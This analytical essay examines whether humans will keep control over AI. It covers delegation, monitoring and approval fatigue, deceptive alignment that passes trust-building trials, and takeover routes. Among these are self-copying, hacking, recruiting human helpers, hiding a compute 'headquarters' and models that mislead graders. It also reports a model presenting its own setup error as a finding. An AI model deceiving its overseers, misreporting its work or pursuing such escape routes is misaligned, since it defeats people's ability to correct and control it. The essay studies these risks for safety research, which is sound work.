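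People can add something even to a strong AI, but the arrangements that make the best use of them don't necessarily keep them in control. A doctor whose diagnosis is one vote among several improves the result, but doesn't supervise the AI and may be outvoted. Dividing up the work also reduces human control, because the person no longer sees everything the AI does.

### Mathematics and research

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a better guide to what a strong AI and an expert can do together. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it after working with the company's AI, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

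By this account the human contributed something, at least early on, but nobody ran the same project without Alpöge, so we can't measure how much. By the end, Alpöge was one of the people best placed to follow the AI's mathematics and still could not keep up with it, and so was no longer in charge, if being in charge means checking each step as it comes.

Alpöge didn't need to check each step because the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every deduction. The people who maintain Lean certified it the next day. A person who picks the goal and has a reliable way to check the result can stay in control of work that is far beyond them. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view, but only in fields like mathematics, where results can be checked without trusting the AI. Business strategy, law and foreign policy have no such check, so people in those fields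 may have to approve decisions they cannot verify.

Open-ended work is also where AI is weakest, and it provides the best evidence that people still contribute. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The October 2026 round covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and the AI passed a task only if it met all of them.

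Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Any researcher who looked at the setup could have caught this mistake, but a reader who saw only the write-up might have missed it.

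Epoch AI ran the test again in November with newer models, and none of the six met the employee standard (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This bias is a serious weakness in a reviewer and suggests that Epoch AI could not yet replace its human editors with another copy of the model.

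Two other measures point the same way. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index came out. The business professor Ethan Mollick had early access to Fable 5.2, and in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) he calls it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. But he adds that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, and that these gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors.

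All of this supports the claim that people add something for now, but not that they always will. Epoch AI had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with other tasks as models reach the required standard. If it does, people's contribution will shrink one task at a time, much as it did in chess, though probably not as completely.

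### Forecasting

Kapoor and Narayanan also make two predictions that can test the idea of irreducible error. The first is that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They mean teams in particular, especially teams with simple automated tools.

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Suppose that the best anyone could say from the available information is that an event has probability *p*. A forecaster who says *q* can expect a score of

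*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term is error that no forecaster can avoid, and the second is error the forecaster adds. If *p* is 70%, the expected score is 0.21 for a perfect forecaster, 0.22 for someone who says 60%, and 0.25 for someone who says 90%. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that the second term is already tiny for skilled people.

However, the first term depends on what the forecaster knows and can work out. Suppose many events all look like 70% chances, but a better analyst can tell that half of them are 95% chances and the other half 45%. The analyst's expected score is about 0.15, well below the "irreducible" 0.21. That floor applied only to forecasters who couldn't tell the two groups apart. An AI that reads more local news than any team of people could, or draws better conclusions from it, might lower the floor in the same way.

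So far the prediction has held. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares AI with human forecasters, language models had overtaken the median member of the public by about May 2026. They still trailed superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, by about 20%. Using a straight-line projection, the institute estimated that the models would catch up in mid-2027.

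If AI models matched superforecasters, that wouldn't refute Kapoor and Narayanan, who predicted only that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people. If the models then levelled off at about the superforecasters' score, that would be good evidence that people were already near the limit of forecasting accuracy, whereas if they kept improving, that would show the score was only a human limit. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that their prediction needs to be more precise, since they don't say how much allowance to make for known human faults such as poor calibration, which means giving probabilities that are systematically too high or too low.

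Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project agree that some forecasting error is irreducible but see no reason why the limit should lie at the human level. They say there isn't really a single human level, since the best forecaster in a village of 100 will lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. In their view, the current champion's skill doesn't show the limit of what is possible, just as the fastest human's running speed of 25 miles an hour doesn't show how fast anything can travel.

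They also argue from history that supposed ceilings on forecasting accuracy have turned out to be too low. Someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified superforecasters, and around 2015 the website Metaculus found better ways of combining many people's forecasts. There is also no evolutionary reason to expect a ceiling at today's level, since our ancestors were not selected for making accurate probabilistic forecasts.

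This is a strong reply to any general claim that people have reached the limit, but a weaker one to the particular prediction. Alexander and colleagues concede that forecasting is a well-chosen example, because people may be closer to the maximum there than in most fields. The advances they list also partly support Kapoor and Narayanan, since people made them by finding better methods and tools, which is how Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to keep up with AI.

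### Persuasion

The second prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Kapoor and Narayanan stress self-interest because most experiments leave it out. They criticise *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others could give up a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity unprompted. Neither result is much evidence of whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

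The most relevant evidence since then is *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. They found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

This evidence meets most of the conditions in the prediction. The humans were highly trained, and the AI's lead over the canvassers was large. It doesn't meet the self-interest condition, because people risk nothing by changing their minds in a debate, and Kapoor and Narayanan had already excluded charitable giving. The evidence therefore doesn't refute their prediction, but it weakens the reasoning behind it. They expected AI to stay level with people because people were already close to the limit of persuasion. If AI can outperform professionals by a factor of nearly three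 at raising money, the professionals were far from the limit in that task, and it would be odd if they were near it only when the listener has something to lose.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 participants. Whenever a certain economic policy came up in conversation, a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of it. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

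This doesn't meet the self-interest condition either, since the participants gave up nothing by changing their views. The comparison of covert and open persuasion also doesn't show whether a trained human would have done better. It is still somewhat reassuring about the danger of an AI slowly steering its users without their noticing. But the open conversation had a large effect, so people can be persuaded even when they know an AI is trying to persuade them.

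Some real cases do involve people acting against their own interests. Several people have died by suicide after conversations with chatbots, including a fourteen-year-old and a Belgian man who had been talking to one for weeks. Another man tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after conversations with a Replika chatbot. It is hard to know how much the chatbots contributed. Abusive partners and cult leaders have also driven people to terrible acts, so these cases can't show that AI is better than humans at driving people to such acts.

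A proper test would have people lose something by complying, such as a large part of their pay, and would compare AI with humans who are good at getting others to do such things. The researchers would still have to decide what "against their own self-interest" means. Victims of fraud act against their interests, but they usually believe that they are about to make money, and the fraudster's skill lies in sustaining that belief. If the prediction covers only people who know that they are harming themselves, it is probably correct, but it leaves out deception.

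It would also leave out many of the requests that matter for control. An administrator who gives an AI agent wider permissions isn't sacrificing anything. The agent will get more done, the administrator will have fewer requests to approve, and any harm may fall mostly on other people. An AI seeking more access would seldom need to persuade anyone to act against their own interests.

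## Whether people will hand over power only to systems that have earned it

An administrator who widens an AI agent's permissions usually hopes to get more work out of it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect administrators to do this only after the agent has done well with less access, and this is the fourth premise of their argument. If it is wrong, people could have all the controls they need and still hand power to systems that haven't earned it.

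### How a system earns access

Kapoor and Narayanan describe adoption as a series of trials. An organisation first tries a system on work where mistakes do little harm. If the system does well, it gets more important work and the access that work requires. If it does badly, its owner shuts it down and its developers redesign it. The principle of least privilege limits access at each stage to what the task requires, so a system trusted to book meetings would not also get access to the payroll.

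Kapoor and Narayanan use this account to answer a thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes the order literally and seizes the world's resources. They think an AI that misreads instructions this badly would show the fault on minor errands, like the robot that steals paperclips, long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They call this "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology" rather than luck.

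Kapoor and Narayanan rely on markets and regulators to keep organisations careful. AI that makes too many errors is bad for business. Where customers can't judge safety for themselves, as with meat or air travel, regulators can make companies pay for the harm they cause. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that companies will always be tempted to let AI do larger jobs from end to end, because human checkpoints slow the work down. They expect the extra risk to discourage this, but it will do so only if companies bear the consequences of the risks they take.

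The trials also have to measure reliability. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others proposes that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An agent can have a high average score and still fail unpredictably, so a buyer who looks only at the average may give it more power too soon.

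### Self-driving cars and social media

The essay's main evidence that markets reward caution is a comparison of four self-driving car companies as of April 2025. Waymo, which reportedly had a strong safety culture and deployed its cars conservatively, had the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse safety results, lost its licence and was about to shut down. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla, which critics often accused of using its customers as beta testers, was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny.

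Four companies make a small sample, and these four differed in money and technology as well as in caution. Kapoor and Narayanan still think that safety caused the differences in success. The link between safety and success is fairly direct for Cruise, which fell behind Waymo largely because it lost its licence. Tesla fits this explanation less well, because it was aggressive and had not failed. They wrote that it remained to be seen how much Tesla's attitude to safety would harm it.

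Cars suit the argument well because people notice a crash, investigators can usually trace its cause, and an official can revoke the company's licence. The essay's own counterexample is social media, where companies gave recommendation algorithms enormous reach with much less attention to safety. Competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely on these algorithms even more, and regulators were slow to act. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that it is very hard to show which social harms the algorithms cause, and that transport has had over a century to develop safety standards. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

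AI agents could cause damage that is obvious at once or damage that is gradual and hard to trace. A company will soon notice if an agent deletes its customer database. But if an agent's advice makes the company's decisions slightly worse each month, or if the company slowly becomes unable to manage without the agent, people may never agree on when things went wrong or what caused it. Trials on minor tasks are much better at catching failures like a deleted database than this slower damage.

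### Military AI

Kapoor and Narayanan exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics that need deeper analysis. They are open about this, but the exclusion leaves out the organisations that could give AI the most dangerous kinds of power.

Their own reasoning suggests that armed forces would be less careful than companies. They see no straightforward reason for countries to race each other into careless adoption, because accidents mostly harm the country where they happen. They point out that there was an arms race in nuclear weapons but none in nuclear power. Military AI is closer to nuclear weapons, since much of the harm from its mistakes would fall on foreigners. Secrecy would also keep outsiders from learning about its failures. Generals may fear that if they wait for a system to prove itself, they will lose to an enemy who doesn't wait. Peacetime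 trials are also a poor guide to how a system will perform in war, when the enemy will be trying to make it fail.

Armed forces have a strong interest in weapons that obey orders, so they may be careful. But the essay gives no reason to expect this, and its account of delegation covers only civilian uses.

### Whether the boldest adopters set the pace

Part of the essay's evidence for slow delegation comes from earlier work on software that predicts people's behaviour. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, Kapoor and Narayanan describe a list of about 50 uses, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots. They think safety is a major reason. As a warning, they cite a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to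 infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. The example also counts against their argument, because hospitals were already using the tool on patients when its weakness was discovered.

Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project reply that Kapoor and Narayanan focus on the most conservative adopters, while the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. In 2025, the social network X released an untested update to its built-in AI, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions despite this very public failure.

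Alexander and colleagues also argue that people now use AI at work without their institution's approval. A hospital that wanted a prediction tool used to need meetings, a contract and training sessions, but now a doctor can just open a chatbot. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

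Consulting an AI can give it power even when people keep the formal authority. A defender of the essay could disagree, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still writes the prescription. But if doctors come to accept nearly every suggestion, the chatbot will have real influence over treatment, although no hospital ever tested it for that role.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of how much autonomy software developers give coding agents in 11 kinds of work. Developers were most likely to give high autonomy for testing (53%) and documentation (51%), and least likely for planning (34%) and security and compliance (39%). This is roughly the order the essay would predict, since bad documentation does less damage than a security flaw. But autonomy varied much more between developers than between kinds of work, though the two together explained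 less than half of the variation. If caution depends heavily on the individual, an organisation with mostly careful staff can still have a few who give an agent far too much access.

How much this matters depends on who suffers when something goes wrong. If a reckless company's agent ruins only that company, others will learn from it and the market will work as the essay says. But if the damage spreads to everyone, the average company's caution won't help. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a careless company could be so large that it "might take down civilization with it", and give this as a reason to keep power decentralised.

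### Systems that behave well in order to be trusted

A system that misunderstands its instructions will find it hard to hide that, but one that understands them perfectly and has different goals might deliberately pass every trial and misbehave only after it has gained enough power. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour.

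A good record is weak evidence that a system isn't deceptive, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 20% of systems are careless, 1% are deceptive and the rest are sound. A strict trial passes 95% of the sound systems and only 5% of the careless ones. The deceptive systems behave well during the trial, so 95% of them pass too. Among the systems that pass, the careless share falls from 20% to 1.3%, but the deceptive share rises slightly, from 1% to 1.2%. More trials of the same kind would remove nearly all the remaining careless systems but hardly any of the deceptive ones.

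Alexander and colleagues compare the problem to espionage. They write that the CIA no doubt has excellent computer security but still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies. Years of good work are little reassurance, because a competent spy would also do good work for years.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect developers to deal with deception both during development and while a system is in use. Developers can look inside an AI system, which nobody can do with a spy, and better AI will be better at detecting deception. If a deceptive system gets through, it still has to overcome defences elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan add that the value of looking inside depends on how developers build the system and how much they invest in learning to interpret it.

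Examining a system's internals would solve the problem if the methods worked well enough, because it doesn't depend on how the system chooses to behave. Testers can also disguise trials as real work, which helps as long as the system can't tell the difference. But relying on these methods changes the original argument. People would be trusting researchers' ability to discover what a system was trying to do, rather than the system's good record in less important jobs, and discovering this is one of the main unsolved problems in alignment.

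### When approval becomes a rubber stamp

Kapoor and Narayanan reject having a person approve every action as a general solution for cases where a system's good record isn't enough. Checking every action destroys most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving actions without really checking them or a less careful competitor wins.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs commands or changes files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests and over time stop paying close attention to what they approve. The high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the requests may deserve approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, helps explain the loss of attention. It found that how closely people monitor an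 agent depends on how risky the task feels and how much they trust the agent, but also on how much time they have and how tired they are.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy allows. It recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. It also suggests showing reviewers proposals with serious mistakes, recording whether they notice the mistakes, and blocking the proposed actions before they take effect.

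Kapoor and Narayanan prefer methods such as monitoring, in which people step in only when necessary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence that people do this. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the period from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that, with experience, people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

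This is plausible, but the most common reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. In 32% of cases users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone good at noticing a stuck agent may not notice one that is quietly doing harm. According to *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025), writers on the subject often fail to distinguish oversight from control. The distinction matters here because a person can watch an agent closely without being able to stop it in time.

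People were also less involved in harder work. Among developers who build their own products on Claude, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex tasks such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Finding security flaws can be dangerous, though not all complex work is, and the essay would lead one to expect more supervision there.

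### Whether people can take power back

Giving a system too much power is a less serious mistake if its owner can reverse it, which requires at least being able to stop the system. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Some of the other ten may have an undocumented stop button. With five of the 30, users could not easily intervene while the agent was carrying out a request. An owner can usually still cut off an agent's access by changing passwords or closing accounts.

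Managing without the agent may be harder afterwards, because the people who used to do the work may have left or lost their skills, and other software may depend on the agent's output. Individuals can also become dependent. Fortune (2026) quotes a man who ran a personal agent day and night and "felt withdrawal" when his computer went offline for six hours. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose some degree of control to AI far below the level of superintelligence. This applies to a company that could switch off its agents but depends on them too heavily to do so.

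Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from AI, argues in *Control Inversion* (November 2025) that people could not take power back from a superintelligent system. Aguirre says that meaningful control requires people to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The paper gives three reasons why they would fail:

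- Control is a contest, and people would be up against something faster and better at strategy.
- Even a perfectly aligned system would think too quickly and deeply for people's control to mean much.
- Competition between developers and the economic pressure to delegate would weaken whatever controls people had.

Aguirre illustrates the second reason with a chief executive whose company runs fifty times faster than the executive does. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company does 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks. In Clark's account in *Import AI 435*, the staff mean well but can't wait for answers, so they find ways around the executive and gradually take over the decisions. Aguirre concludes that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will "less and less bestow power" as tools do, and will instead absorb it.

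Aguirre's earlier *Keep the Future Human* describes existing AI as capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. A system that was highly capable, general and autonomous could replace people altogether. This suggests people could keep AI as a tool by limiting its autonomy, which is close to what Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.

Clark, who works at Anthropic, finds the slow executive analogy "quite persuasive". Clark adds that such arguments are becoming harder to rebut because problems that Aguirre and others warned about for years, including misalignment, now appear in deployed systems.

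There are still good replies. A company's shareholders may meet only once a year, yet they keep some control over managers who make decisions every day. They do this by setting goals, limiting what managers may do and replacing those who perform badly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) doesn't discuss Aguirre's paper but similarly says that, as automation grows, people's control may depend less on approving each action and more on keeping authority over an AI's objectives, its limits and the procedures for intervening.

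Shareholders can do this partly because their auditors work as fast as the managers. The slow executive has no such help, but would find it much easier to keep control with loyal assistants who worked at the company's speed. Kapoor and Narayanan claim that people will have AI about as capable as any they need to control, which amounts to giving the executive these assistants. The reply therefore depends on the assistants being loyal.

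It also does little to answer Aguirre's third reason, a prediction that people will delegate too much. Aguirre accepts that control might be possible in theory, with formally verified systems whose capability developers expand gradually and with extreme care. This resembles the essay's series of trials. But Aguirre thinks this approach would require a near-complete reversal of current practice, while Kapoor and Narayanan think organisations already work in much this way.

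### How much people had delegated by late 2026

Anthropic's measurements from late 2025 and early 2026 mostly support Kapoor and Narayanan. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled in length in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was steady across model releases, so it probably reflected users' growing trust as well as better AI. METR, which evaluates AI, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from that period, had an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The two measures aren't directly comparable, since a fast AI may finish a five-hour task in minutes, but Anthropic concludes that users gave its models less autonomy than the models could handle.

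Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other developers had built on its models. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible. Claude made these classifications, often without being able to see the whole system. Still, most delegation appears to have been cautious, at least among Anthropic's customers early in the year.

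Other figures show that people are quickly delegating more work to AI. The share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of coding agents more than doubled after late 2025, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the figure at Anthropic had reached 90% by November. Other companies may be well behind. EconoTimes describes a survey in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

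AI writes code at Google, but engineers still have authority over it because they approve it. Careful approval becomes harder as the amount of code per engineer grows. Alexander and colleagues argue that AI companies, governments and armed forces are the adopters that matter most, and AI companies are skilled users with little regulation to slow them down. If these companies delegate to AI much faster than everyone else, figures for the whole economy will be a poor measure of the danger, because the companies also have the most capable systems.

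There is less evidence on governments. Alexander and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed that year with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Neither figure shows how much authority the AI had. They also recount reports from April 2025 that officials might have used AI to set US tariffs, because the rates matched a method that popular chatbots suggested. The government denied it. If the reports were right, a chatbot affected world trade without any official permission.

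Many companies have also deployed agents that act without supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that six of its 30 agents could start work in response to an event, such as a new email, and carry out the task without human involvement. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes agents moving into daily use during 2026 and says their autonomy challenges traditional human oversight.

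Some people also run personal agents around the clock. In February 2026, Fortune reported growing excitement about AI that works while its owner sleeps. The man who missed his agent when it went offline said he woke up to find it had organised files, drafted three project plans and booked travel. But early users said such agents were fragile, unpredictable and hard work to manage.

One person's travel plans are a small thing to delegate, but anyone who left such an agent to work alone overnight was giving it access before it had proved reliable. Kapoor and Narayanan expect systems to prove reliable first.

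## Whether an AI could gain power that nobody gave it

People who expect an AI takeover worry more about access that nobody chose to give an AI than about access an owner allows, for example by leaving an agent running overnight. They dispute the third premise, that people control what an AI can reach. They say that a capable enough AI with the wrong goals could start with the little access it needs to be useful, then get computers, money and helpers for itself until people could no longer stop it.

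### Five versions of the argument

In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an AI becomes good at AI research, improves itself, and ends up far better than people at skills such as hacking, persuasion, planning and making money. It hides what it can do while people could still stop it, and acts openly only once it expects to win.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the argument into six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He estimated the probability that each step would happen by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

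1. People become able to build AI that makes plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at important tasks such as science and strategy (65%).
2. They have strong incentives to build and use it (80%).
3. Building such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
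5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. The outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%, an estimate Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. Kapoor and Narayanan's claim bears most directly on the fifth step, that people fail to contain misaligned AI. Carlsmith thought people would more likely than not contain it even if it had already done a trillion dollars of damage. A reader who put the probability of failure at 4% would get about 0.5% overall without being more hopeful than Carlsmith about alignment.

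The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra described a more gradual route in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). In her scenario, a company trains a model by rewarding it whenever people approve of its results. The model learns to win approval, which sometimes means misleading the people who grade it. Because the model is so useful, the company runs many copies and lets them do most of its research, until nobody there can follow the work. By then the company has given the copies most of the power they end up with, and they have both a reason and an opportunity to take the rest by seizing the computers that determine their rewards.

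In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems would be dangerous enough even with only roughly human abilities, if there were as many of them as there are people and they worked together. Karnofsky assumes that they would want to defeat humanity and considers whether they could.

At the other extreme, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could gain power that nobody gave it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a story in which an AI copies itself out of its developer's computers and gathers money and human helpers, but they don't base their argument on those details. They compare a superintelligence to a strong chess engine, because anyone can predict that the engine will beat them without being able to predict its moves.

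This is a fair point about moves, but in chess both sides start with the same pieces. An engine that starts without its queen and both rooks will lose to a strong player. Kapoor and Narayanan claim, in effect, that people can keep AI at a similar disadvantage. To answer them, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show how an AI that starts with very little power would gain more, so the details of the routes do matter.

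### What each route needs from the physical world

The routes these writers describe are mostly things that human criminals, spies and businesses already do. All of them need something outside the AI.

| Route | What the AI would need |
|---|---|
| Copying itself | Computers powerful enough to run it, with electricity and cooling, whose owner doesn't notice or doesn't object |
| Breaking into computers | Machines that other people keep running and can repair, disconnect or switch off |
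| Earning or stealing money | Somewhere to keep it, and sellers willing to deal with the AI or someone acting for it |
| Recruiting or deceiving people | Helpers with hands and legal identities who keep working and keep quiet |

An AI that gains access to enough computers can run many copies of itself, a route to power that humans don't have. This route also depends more than any other on scarce equipment, because the most capable models run on expensive specialised chips, most of which are in large data centres.

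Karnofsky expects a hostile AI to combine the routes to get a "headquarters", property where it can run computers without anyone shutting them down. Human allies could rent the building in their own names, so the authorities would see an ordinary business. Or the AI could stay on a company's servers and fake evidence that it was doing the company's work. In either case, it would use the site to make money, buy more computers and recruit more people.

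Karnofsky thinks that keeping AI scarce would not remove the danger. If people limited human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers, the rest would be what Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". An escaped AI could rent or break into some of those computers and face little competition for them.

An AI that could pay for things would need to steal and deceive less, but many sellers want to know who is buying. An AI with human allies could easily get round this, so much depends on whether it could find people to help it. Studies of persuasion suggest that AI can be very convincing, though they haven't tested whether it can recruit people for a long and dangerous conspiracy.

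### How many copies could run

Karnofsky's main evidence that AI could outnumber people is an estimate based on Cotra's earlier "biological anchors" report, which used comparisons with the brain to forecast how much computing advanced AI would take. Training a large model takes far more computing than running it, so the developer of the first human-level AI would have enough computers to run a huge number of copies as soon as training ended.

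Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time.

A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this equals the work of a little over 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6% of the world's roughly 5 billion people of working age. Karnofsky adds that the copies would outnumber the staff of Google or Intel by more than a thousand to one, and the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one. They could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each.

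If training took a year, the computers used for it could then run about 300 million copies of the AI at once. If it took three months, they could run about 1.3 billion, because the computers would have to be four times as powerful to finish training in that time.

The result depends on estimates of the computing power needed to train the AI and to run it. Karnofsky's figure for running it is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and changing only that figure to the central one would cut the total to about 30 million. Karnofsky points out that using all of the report's central assumptions would make the total larger, because they also put the computing power for training higher. Even 30 million skilled workers would be an enormous workforce, so the general point holds even if the estimate is fairly far off.

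It is much less clear who would control this workforce. The computers in the estimate belong to the developer, so a rogue AI could use them only if the developer ran the copies believing they were loyal, or failed to notice that they had stopped working for it. An AI that escaped without any computers would have to rent or steal some. If training had taken a year, one ten-thousandth of the developer's computers would run about 30,000 copies, a workforce the size of a large company's rather than a country's. The copies would also share the same blind spots, so a trick that caught one might catch the rest.

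The estimate therefore supports Cotra's story, in which people hand over most of the power, better than a story in which an AI takes all of it. The estimate also leaves out the AI that people would have on their side. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power between different owners of AI doesn't help if the AI systems all side with each other against people.

### What could hold a rogue AI back

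An AI needs people to make its chips, maintain the buildings that house them and run the power grid. The chips wear out, and making new ones takes some of the most complicated factories and supply chains in the world. An AI that attacked the people who do this work would endanger its own survival, at least until it had robots that could replace them.

The AI would also have to stay hidden. Karnofsky accepts that if everyone could see what it was doing, people could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers. The AI would have to buy equipment and direct its helpers without anyone working out why, and every new helper could give it away. Karnofsky compares the situation to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid attacks that would fail until they see a chance to win together. There may be warning signs, but the change from peace to fighting can be quick.

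The RAND Corporation, which does research on national security, published a report in 2025 on whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change, and set aside whether it would try.

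They concluded that nuclear weapons probably wouldn't be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, some people would survive. Disease was a plausible threat, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the AI would have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction either. An AI could in principle make the planet uninhabitable with much stronger greenhouse gases, but it would have to get factories to produce vast quantities of them without international monitors stopping it.

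According to Scientific American, the RAND team found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep going without people once society began to collapse. The team still thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

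Control of physical systems and human help are the kinds of power that Kapoor and Narayanan want people to withhold, so the report supports their view that capability alone isn't enough. But extinction is a much harder goal than takeover. An AI whose only goal was control could leave people alive to run its power stations. Kings depended completely on the farmers who fed them, and usually kept power. Dependence on people gives an AI a reason not to kill them, but it protects their freedom only if they can refuse to work for the AI. And once an AI had control, it would have no deadline for becoming self-sufficient.

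The first requirement is also doubtful, because Bostrom argues that an AI could kill people as a side effect of taking resources for another purpose.

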